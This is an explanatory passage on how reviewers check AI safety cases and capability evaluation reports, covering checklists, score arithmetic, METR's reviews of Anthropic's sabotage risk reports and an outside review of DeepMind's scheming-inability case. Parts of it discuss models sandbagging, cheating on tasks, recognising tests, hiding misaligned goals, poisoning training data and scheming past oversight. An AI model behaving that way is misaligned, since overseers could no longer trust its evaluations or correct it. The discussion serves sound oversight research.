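Some of the best items concern bias. To check for confirmation bias, authors ask whether they have looked for evidence against the claim and for other explanations of the evidence in its favour. In the example, they notice that they chose an unusually difficult test task, which made the model look less capable, and replace it with an easier one. To check for overconfidence, they compare their methods with independent ones and find that similar tests have failed to show a model's full ability.

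Other items are harder to use, such as whether the authors have mitigated potential "Black Swan Events" or acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable. An author could answer yes to both without learning anything. Laitenberger and colleagues criticised software checklists for the same weakness.

The checklist would probably help a reviewer find some of the defects in the invented report. The equivocation item could lead to D5, because the claim is about helping a person and the evidence is about solving tasks alone. The overconfidence item could lead to D4, the missing tools. No item leads directly to the number of attempts (D1) or the contradictory scores (D2). Barrett and colleagues intended the checklist mainly for authors and did not test how many flaws people find with it.

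### Proposers and assessors

In role-based review, a proposer defends the safety case while an assessor attacks it. The assessor can insist on an answer, which isn't possible with a checklist. Unlike a perspective-based reader, who represents a user of the document, the assessor only tries to find where the argument fails.

*Computer-assisted safety argument review* describes rules for such a dialogue and software to enforce them. The proposer enters the argument in GSN. The assessor can then respond to any part of it in six ways: offer a counter-argument, demand that the proposer resolve a conflict between two statements, challenge a statement, ask a yes-or-no question, ask for clarification, or comment. The proposer has to respond to everything before ending their turn, and can always withdraw a claim. In the invented report, the assessor would demand that the proposer resolve the conflict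 between the scores of 6 and 9, ask for clarification about the missing number of attempts, and challenge D5.

The software records every exchange, so nobody can drop an awkward question unnoticed. Its developers tried the first version with four safety engineers and two usability experts. For the latest version, two engineers each spent about an hour playing both parts. They completed their tasks and liked the system, but the trial tested only whether people could use the software, and not whether it would help them find more flaws than a checklist would.

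Barrett and colleagues recommend a similar division of work for AI developers. The team that writes the safety case first looks for flaws in it, for instance by imagining that the system has failed and asking why. Language models can also suggest defeaters, but people still have to judge them. Colleagues who didn't write the case then look for flaws, followed by outsiders, such as the six people who reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case. The team revises the case after each round and records the doubts that remain.

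Barrett and colleagues compare this to a trial, where the biases of the defence and the prosecution are supposed to cancel out. The comparison is only partly convincing. A court has a judge or jury, but in the software's dialogue the proposer and the assessor are meant to agree. The biases also cancel out only if the two sides are reasonably well matched. An AI developer has the model, the test logs and a large staff, while an outside assessor may have a few weeks and a redacted report, so the developer's bias is likely to dominate.

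Their strongest practical example is an external review that found a missile defence system could launch by accident. A participant credited this partly to the reviewers' different mindset, because they weren't strongly inclined to confirm that the system was safe. A single anecdote can't show how often outsiders find something this serious.

### Building a counter-case

An assessor who only responds to the author's argument may accept its structure without noticing. One way to avoid this is to build a counter-case, a separate structured argument that the safety case fails to justify its conclusion. SCSC discusses a stronger version, an "unsafe case", which is an argument that the system is unsafe.

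A counter-case and an unsafe case carry different burdens of proof. For a counter-case against the invented report, a reviewer could argue that the conclusion depends on tools, people and later updates, which the tests leave out. For an unsafe case, the reviewer would have to show that M helps attackers, which probably means running new tests. An outside reviewer with only the document can therefore usually build a counter-case but not an unsafe case. A successful counter-case shows that the developer hasn't justified the conclusion, but leaves open whether M is dangerous.

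*Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a third possibility. The researchers worked with an expert assessor to build the argument that an assessor would want to see for the system that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. An applicant would normally claim that the whole system is safe and divide that into claims about its requirements and its construction. The researchers started instead from one specific worry, that a failure in the equipment supplying signals to the system could stop it from shutting the reactor down.

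This worry involves both the requirements and the construction, so an applicant might address half of it in each branch and never connect the halves. The assessor's version gives a way to check that connection. Gao and colleagues suspect that several small arguments of this kind may work as well as one large one. They present a method and an example but don't compare the flaws assessors find with and without the method.

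An assessor reviewing an AI risk report might start from the claim that an attacker with ordinary customer access gets no serious help from the model. They could then follow that claim through the sections on the model's abilities, its safeguards and the attackers, which may be in three separate chapters. If the chapter on safeguards assumes weak attackers and the chapter on abilities assumes strong safeguards, the assessor has found a circular argument that someone reading one chapter at a time could miss.

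### Can a well-formed argument still be wrong?

A safety argument can pass a review of its structure and still have a false conclusion. Gao and colleagues give two examples from nuclear power. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, analysts thought a small coolant leak was less dangerous than a large one, so analysing the large one seemed enough. The small leak turned out to be worse. At Fukushima, engineers knew about tsunamis and built a seawall, but the waves were higher than they had planned for. In both cases, an argument could have had a claim for each hazard, evidence for each claim and no circular reasoning, and still have been wrong.

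Kelly's process partly answers the objection, because checking the form is only its second step. In the later steps and the evidence audit, a reviewer should ask how anyone knows the height of the largest wave. A clear structure helps the reviewer see which premise the whole argument depends on, but the reviewer still needs to know about earthquakes to challenge that premise.

Hazards that nobody has thought of are harder to address. Gao and colleagues recommend making an explicit claim about them, supported by indirect precautions such as conservative design, diverse equipment and several layers of defence. They also recommend arguing that the method for finding hazards was suitable, that the team was qualified, and that an additional search found nothing. The last argument again relies on the exception to arguing from ignorance, so it is only as good as the search.

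Nuclear engineers also have the advantage that they tend to use technology with a long record. AI developers release models that are only months old, so they have to rely more on searching for hazards and on precautions that would limit the harm from an unexpected one.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, notice and remember information that supports what one already believes. Nancy Leveson thinks safety cases encourage it, and proposes that the goal of certification should instead be to show that the system is unsafe.

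SCSC largely accepts the criticism but not the remedy, since people who only look for danger could develop the opposite bias. It suggests redefining a safety case so that the author must argue for both the safe and the unsafe characteristics of the system, in one document or two. It also argues that a safety case can succeed without establishing its main claim, because the decision-maker learns something important if the author concludes that the evidence isn't good enough.

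That is a reasonable standard, but many authors would find it hard to meet. An engineer who has spent a year on a safety case will probably not want to conclude that it fails, and a company with a release date has even less reason to want that. SCSC also describes disconfirmation bias, where people examine unwelcome evidence closely but accept welcome evidence with little scrutiny. An author who has to argue both sides could easily write a weak case that the system is unsafe. This is a good reason to have someone else argue that side, even though outside critics have their own biases.

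Gao and colleagues find another source of bias in how people build these arguments. An author usually starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and only then looks for evidence to support them, although the logic runs from the evidence to the claim. Because the diagram already has a place for the evidence, almost any test result on the right subject may seem to fit. Starting from the evidence and asking what it supports might help, though researchers haven't settled which order is better. A reviewer can do this with a finished document by covering the conclusion and reading the results first. From the invented report's results, most people would conclude only that one version of M, without its usual tools, solved either 6 or 9 of 40 tasks.

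## How do reviewers check a capability evaluation report?

Reviewers need only the report to check whether it includes the necessary information and whether its numbers are consistent. They need some knowledge of the subject to judge whether the testers brought out the model's full ability and whether the test measures what the conclusion is about. Errors in the tasks or the scoring are the hardest to catch because they rarely show in the report. In most known cases, someone found them by examining the tasks or the records of what the model did.

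### Is the necessary information there?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Its 28 items cover the threat, how the testers built and graded the test, elicitation (the prompting, tools and attempts they used to bring out the model's best performance), the scores, a comparison, such as with human performance, and the interpretation of the results. Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

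Each item has a minimum, worth half a point, and a stricter standard, worth a full point. One item covers which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. Developers meet the minimum if they state whether a score could be strong evidence either way. For full credit, they must also give the score ranges, justify them, and disclose whether they chose them before running the test. In an example answer by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test would rule out expert-level ability, because that is what science undergraduates score.

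McCaslin and colleagues think much of STREAM also applies to cyber tests, so it is fair to try some of it on the invented report about Model M.

| STREAM item, shortened | Invented report | Defect raised |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the test suit the threat, and what are its limits? | No explanation | D5, failing alone is not the same as being no help |
| Which scores would rule the ability in or out, and why? | 20%, with no reason | The unexplained threshold |
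| Which version did the testers use, and how does it compare with the released one? | The 1 March snapshot, with no comparison | Possibly D6, later updates |
| How many runs were there, and how uncertain is the score? | Neither given | D1, attempts absent; D3, no uncertainty |
| What were the results under other testing conditions? | None given | D4, tools missing from the test |

These items work better than the earlier six-question checklist, mainly because several require a reason as well as a fact. They even lead a reviewer to object to the unexplained threshold. But no item leads to D2, the contradictory scores, because STREAM covers whether a figure is present, not whether it agrees with the other figures.

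Real reports have many of the same gaps. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, before STREAM came out. Of the 23 items, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were at best partly met, and 7 were not met by any. No developer gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or specified what result would prove its conclusions wrong. On its best-documented test, the Claude report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable items, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. These companies were among the most open at the time, so a typical developer probably disclosed less.

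Missing information can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed little beyond steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and might have matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge, because the experts took a harder version of the test.

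Some of these gaps remain. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that its newest model hadn't crossed the company's second biology threshold, but complained that readers still couldn't tell what score would have crossed it.

Even checking whether information is present takes some judgement. For most tests, two of the three researchers in the 2025 comparison scored the report separately. All three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They also let the companies comment before finalising the scores.

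A developer's report on a badly flawed test could get full marks on STREAM, as long as the report contains what a reader needs to discover the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist also covers the quality of the test. It is for benchmarks in which a model carries out multi-step tasks, often with tools. Zhu and colleagues present it in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). They start from two conditions. Task validity means that a model can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means that the scoring marks a task as complete if and only if the model completed it. They found, for example, that TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted some empty responses as successes, which violates outcome validity.

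*Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies this checklist to its own benchmark, in which AI agents try to improve on published machine-learning results. The researchers kept the test data away from the agents, had a separate agent compute the scores, and had another inspect each run for cheating. They acknowledged having no human researchers for comparison. They used pilot runs to discover which shortcuts to block. A reader with only the finished paper and the checklist could confirm that they did pilot runs, but not that they had found every shortcut.

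### Do the numbers hold?

The simplest numerical check is to compare every figure in the text with the same figure in the tables and in the developer's other documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the wrong numbers for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic corrected them in September 2025, four weeks after publishing the right ones in a document about its next model. During those four weeks, a reviewer could have noticed the difference by comparing the two documents.

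A reviewer can also check whether a score is possible. With one attempt at each of 40 tasks, each success adds 2.5 percentage points, so a model can score 15% or 17.5% but not 16%. A score of 16% would mean that the testers ran tasks more than once, weighted the tasks or made a mistake.

The score of 6 out of 40 in the invented report is possible but, as the statistician found earlier, its Wilson interval includes the 20% threshold. There is a shortcut for checking this without calculating the interval. If *s* is the score, *t* the threshold and *n* the number of tasks, the interval excludes the threshold only when

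|*s* − *t*| > 1.96 × √(*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*).

For a threshold of 20% and 40 tasks, the right-hand side is 12.4 percentage points, so M's score, which is 5 points below the threshold, is not clearly below it. To be clearly below, M would have had to solve three tasks or fewer. The 9 tasks in the results table would put M above the threshold, but not clearly above it. With about 250 tasks, a score of 15% would have been clearly below the threshold. The calculation treats the tasks as a random sample of everything an attacker might attempt, which they almost certainly aren't, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

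The number of attempts could matter even more. Suppose M had one attempt at each task and a 15% chance of success on every one. With ten attempts at each, it would solve about 80% of the tasks at least once, since 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80. If M instead always solves the same six tasks and always fails the rest, its score would still be 15% after ten attempts. The published score is the same in both cases, but M would be far more useful to a patient attacker in the first. A reviewer needs the results for each task over several attempts to tell the two cases apart.

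### Did the testers get the best out of the model?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt. This is a problem for developers who want to claim that a model can't do something dangerous, because that is a claim about an upper bound.

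A reviewer has to judge how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed. Anthropic has acknowledged that some of its past evaluations did not use basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several answers. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025) that companies generally underestimate their models' capabilities in this way and don't publish enough for outsiders to tell by how much.

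Reviewers can usefully ask for the score at several levels of effort. If M solves 15% of the tasks with one attempt, 22% with five and 30% with ten, they have no reason to think that ten attempts reach its limit. A score that stops rising is more reassuring, though a different technique could still raise it. For D4, the obvious request is a retest with the missing tools.

If a model's safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests, a low score may reflect the refusals, and an attacker who gets around the safeguards could get much more help. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards. Reviewers shouldn't assume that the version without safeguards will score higher. McCaslin and colleagues note that it sometimes scores lower, perhaps because the training that removes refusals damages other abilities.

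### Does the test measure what the conclusion is about?

A test has construct validity if it measures the property that the conclusion is about. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". The post is mainly about how models tend to respond to risky requests, rather than what they can do, but both kinds of test can lack construct validity.

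Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's main example, the refusal rate in conversations about suicide. A model that refuses every such question would score perfectly on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail people who need support or directions to human help. Anthropic also recommends testing longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may provide that information by the fifth.

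In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, two questions she learned as a biochemist. In her example, a model spots errors that someone has added to published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help a person work out why an experiment failed, although the two skills may overlap.

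A reviewer who asks her questions will find D5, the gap between M working alone and a person working with its help. Writing the measurement and the claim next to each other takes a minute and is more specific than asking in general whether a test is valid. But the reviewer then has to decide how much the gap matters, and knowing how attackers work helps with that.

The answer format can also change what a test measures. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer from several options, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation that created the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the limit of what the easier version could measure. OpenAI disclosed the format,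 but only a reader who knew the test well would have realised that it could hide an improvement.

In a separate list of criteria, Anthropic advises evaluators to test the product they are making claims about, since results from the API may not hold for a consumer chatbot.

Even a test with weak construct validity may be enough to justify caution. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded that biological-risk evaluations arguably don't measure important physical obstacles to making a weapon, so they are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make one. But it thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting stricter safeguards as a precaution, because the risk was plausible. The same gap would be much more serious in a report that concluded the model was harmless.

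Models that recognise a test pose a newer problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour. By Anthropic's scoring, 43% of the transcripts showed the model internally treating the situation as a test in a way that affected a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic published these rates but gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

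In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one might expect models to behave better when they know that someone is testing them. The test gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour, but it was still useful for comparing models, because those with better scores tended to behave better in real use. For a capability evaluation, the corresponding worry is that a model might deliberately do badly, which would make its score a poor guide to its ability.

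### Are the tasks and scores sound?

So far the reviewer has assumed that the tasks have correct answers and that the scoring recognises them. Both assumptions fail surprisingly often. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported mislabelled and unanswerable questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects. Human developers had screened the problems for mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the full set. The share is probably lower among the remaining problems, since OpenAI audited the ones most likely to be flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

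Flawed tests make a model look less capable than it is, whereas problems familiar to the model inflate its score. When a report is used to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, flawed tests are the bigger worry, because they could push the model's score below a threshold.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder alternative, and judged about 30% of its 731 public tasks to be broken. In both audits, people found the defects by examining the individual tasks. A developer's report of a model's score on either benchmark would not reveal them.

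Outsiders had even less chance of finding the errors in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, because most of the problems are unpublished. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, disclosed the errors in June 2026, when it released a version with corrections to 42% of the problems. Mathematicians had carefully written and reviewed these problems, so many private safety tests, which fewer people have checked, probably also contain errors.

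Reviewers cannot find some defects without the developer's own records. In the first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model on only the public training problems from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. But it had trained the model on a reshuffled mix that also included public test problems, and the card's chart showed scores on the public test set. Anthropic corrected the statement and replaced the chart with scores on a set of problems it had not used in training.

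In other cases the problem is how the model reached its answers. After improving its method of checking Claude Opus 4.6's runs on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, Anthropic discovered 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so losing three correct answers should lower the score by 0.24 points, which matches the reported drop. A reader can confirm that arithmetic but couldn't have discovered the 11 answers from the original score.

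Cheating can have a far larger effect. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, and at over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

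Neither rule is clearly better. Cheating doesn't show whether a model can do the task, and finding a shortcut may itself take skill. METR could disclose the problem because it ran the tests and could see how the model had reached its results. If it had published only one estimate, readers could not have known that the other differed by a factor of more than 20.

Automated graders are another source of error. Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers, and Anthropic warns that these graders can favour long answers or models from the same company. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a grader that rates an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. STREAM has an item on whether the developer compared the grader with human experts. If the developer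 didn't, a reviewer would need to read and regrade some of the answers.

### When the report isn't enough

A checklist is most useful for the first check and gets less useful as the questions become harder.

| Question | What a checklist can do | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information there? | Most of the work | Some judgement about partial answers |
| Do the numbers hold? | Remind the reviewer to compare and recalculate | The developer's other reports, and results for each task |
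| Did the testers try hard enough? | Reveal what they tried | Experience with the model, and often a rerun |
| Does the test fit the conclusion? | Raise the question | Knowledge of the threat |
| Are the tasks and answers correct? | Reveal whether anyone checked | The tasks and the answer key |
| Is the scoring right? | Reveal how it worked | Transcripts |

Reruns take substantial resources, and only someone with access to the model can do them. Reading transcripts takes fewer resources, and a small sample can reveal a common problem. Suppose M solved 6 tasks and failed 34, and 12 of the failures were refusals that the testers counted as inability. A reviewer who reads five of the failed transcripts at random has about a 91% chance of seeing at least one refusal, and reading ten raises this to more than 99%. Excluding the refusals would raise M's success rate from 15% to 21% (6 of the 28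 tasks it attempted), which is above the threshold.

Rare problems are much harder to find this way. If only one of the 34 failures had a scoring error, a reviewer who read ten transcripts would have a 29% chance of seeing it. One error would rarely change the conclusion, but here M is only two tasks short of the threshold, so reading all 34 would be worthwhile.

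## What have outside reviews of AI companies' safety documents found?

Between October 2025 and May 2026, the nonprofit METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports and one section of a third. It agreed with the main conclusion each time, but found that the last of these documents didn't contain enough evidence to establish it. Six researchers who reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026 were more critical. Most of the objections in these reviews are about weak reasoning. The reviewers found some important ones only because they could question the developer.

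### How METR grades a risk report

METR first picks out the claims the argument depends on. Developers don't always mark these, so the choice takes judgement. METR then gives each claim two grades. "Adequacy of information" covers whether the developer explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities it could easily clear up. "Analytical rigor" covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about the strength of its evidence. In a separate column, METR states whether it agrees with the claim, using any evidence it has, including from outside the report.

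METR also lists its individual objections and ranks them by how much they matter to the report's main conclusion.

| Severity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor | Very unlikely to change the main conclusion |
| Significant | Adds meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but doesn't affect the main conclusion |
| Critical | Likely to affect the main conclusion |

The grading scheme first appears in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and contribute to a later catastrophe. METR graded 16 claims, fully agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two.

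One of METR's minor objections was that Anthropic had treated the ease of tricking Opus 4 into ignoring its rules as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought the two were almost unrelated. A significant objection was that Anthropic had rated how complex a model's actions would have to be to poison training data without explaining how it arrived at the rating. METR thought even current models might be capable of such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

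METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of the test scenarios were artificial, so the model might have recognised them as tests, and METR knew of some low-severity bad behaviour that the tests had missed. METR also compared the report with the previous one, from 2025, in which Anthropic's argument had explicitly depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. The new report left this condition out, although part of the argument still needed it.

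In the final versions of METR's three reviews, 30 of the 34 open objections are about reasoning and four are about missing information. Anthropic had supplied some missing information by then, so the share of objections about missing information was probably a little higher at first. Even so, a reviewer who only checked whether information was present would have missed most of what METR found.

### Sixteen opinions about one model

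METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most critical of the three. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so couldn't automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields, so it inferred that the risk in those fields was low too.

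Opus 4.6 had become too good for most of Anthropic's tests of research ability, so the case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 40%. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, the survey would not have ruled out a substantial risk.

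Three participants thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR worried that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but nothing in them suggested strong pressure.

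Anthropic also followed up only on the worrying answers, which can make a result look safer but not more dangerous. If some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, Anthropic had no similar conversation with them that could have revealed it.

One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had counted them as a no. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one didn't directly answer.

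A careful reader could have found the five original answers in Anthropic's system card for the model, but not the missing one. In its March review, which covered the same survey, METR wrongly wrote that all five respondents had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned of the error only after Anthropic shared more details for the later review.

METR also thought the survey's wording might push people towards low answers. Staff could see from the title and opening line that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy. The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated both this problem and the small number of participants as minor issues.

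That rating for the sample size seems right. If the 16 were a random sample of the staff and all had answered "no", up to about 17% of the staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). A larger survey would narrow that range, but someone who answered "no" could still think the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately, because its controlled trials had shown that people are poorly calibrated about how AI affects their work.

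Two of METR's objections would remain even if the survey were perfect. First, AI could create the same dangers by greatly speeding up AI research without fully automating it, for example if models did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other risky fields. METR thought it probably would be, but wanted evidence, such as comparisons between models and human experts in each field.

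In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating any key field since its release. This is decent evidence about the model, but much of it didn't exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it can't show that Anthropic's argument was good enough at the time.

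The verdict also shows a weakness in the severity scale, because the same flaw can be rated significant or critical depending on what the reviewers know from other sources. METR rated none of its objections as critical because outside evidence had convinced it that the conclusion was true. Without this evidence, METR says, it would have requested much more information and called some objections critical if Anthropic couldn't provide it. Someone who skims the table will see "Agree" next to the main conclusion and could easily miss that METR thinks the report fails to establish it.

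### What came out of the correspondence

The missing survey answer is one of several hidden defects that METR found by asking questions. In 2025, it gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to do worse at dangerous tasks and that METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's best performance. Another item concerned whether training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, which testers read for signs of bad motives. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR requested details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible, which it apparently hadn't known when it wrote the draft. It then revised parts of the report.

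METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers, but METR managed to interview only one before publishing. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview with a volunteer isn't very reassuring.

For the March review, METR sent more than two dozen questions. Some answers led it to drop an objection, while others revealed new problems. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training environments rewarded models for seeking power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic had done a basic human check of that 4%, so METR wasn't very worried. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less concerned about that result but slightly more suspicious that the other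 experiments had undiscovered problems.

This kind of questioning still depends on the developer being honest and knowing the answers. For example, METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models.

### Six reviewers and DeepMind's safety case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which the reviewers had much less contact with the developer. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, so a model lacking either would be safe. DeepMind then gave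 test results as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither ability.

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months in total. They studied the review method, read the case separately and then divided up a structured analysis based on Assurance 2.0. The analysis included checking the logic, modelling the system, looking for ways it could cause harm and building three counter-cases. The table groups some of their main findings by the same kinds of defect as in the invented report about Model M.

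| Defect in the DeepMind case | Kind |
|---|---|
| "Severe harm" has no definition | Missing information |
| The abstract has "almost certainly incapable", the argument diagram "could not" | Internal inconsistency |
| The tests cover the model alone, the claim covers the model in use | Weak step from evidence to claim |
| A premise rests on "threat modelling and examples" that the paper doesn't contain | Missing information |
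| DeepMind lists doubts but doesn't assess the risk that remains | Doubt left unaddressed |

Barrett and colleagues drew their own diagram of the system to show what DeepMind's tests left out. It has 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls and human reviewers, and the tests examined only one, the language model. Memory and tools could give the model information about its situation that it lacked during the tests. This gap between the model and the system resembles D4, the missing tools in the invented report.

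The reviewers also couldn't tell where the system would run, because DeepMind's claim was about "internal deployment", which might mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear how long the claim would hold. DeepMind extended it to immediate successors within a four-month window, but during that time it would be improving some of the abilities in question, because planning and situational awareness also make a model more useful.

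The reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that the model didn't show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, and only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They didn't publish numbers because the inputs were too subjective. The two people who did this work found that it made them think harder about the evidence, but the output wasn't directly useful.

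Some of the criticism may be too demanding. Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had published it as research. Missing hazard records matter much less in a research paper. They also objected that DeepMind provided no "proof" that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming, but an inductive argument can't prove that. They described the case as more explicit than most public justifications for deploying a leading model. That made its flaws easier to find, so a long list of defects doesn't mean that DeepMind's argument was worse than its competitors'.

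### Do two software failures refute the argument?

DeepMind's claim about stealth depends on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, a model under similar oversight would need to be just as skilled to cause such harm. DeepMind supported the premise with little more than a short paragraph about how well oversight of employees has worked in the past.

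Barrett and colleagues searched for counterexamples and found two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past the usual controls and into a powerful system without anyone needing to be stealthy.

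The CrowdStrike example is much stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, which isn't severe by that definition.

DeepMind could reply that both incidents were accidents and that its premise is about sabotage, but someone who wanted to cause an outage could presumably make the same kind of change on purpose. A better reply would be that neither incident was severe enough. In a different paper, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and a software outage might not qualify. Whether the counterexample succeeds therefore depends mostly on what counts as severe harm, which the safety case never defines.

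### What did they see on the first reading?

Before the structured analysis, each of the six reviewers wrote down their initial doubts and whether they thought the case was complete. Barrett and colleagues report in an appendix that these lists, at least when combined, already contained many of the points they later developed. They could also already tell that the case was incomplete. Readers with more experience of AI, evaluations and safety engineering identified more of the problems immediately.

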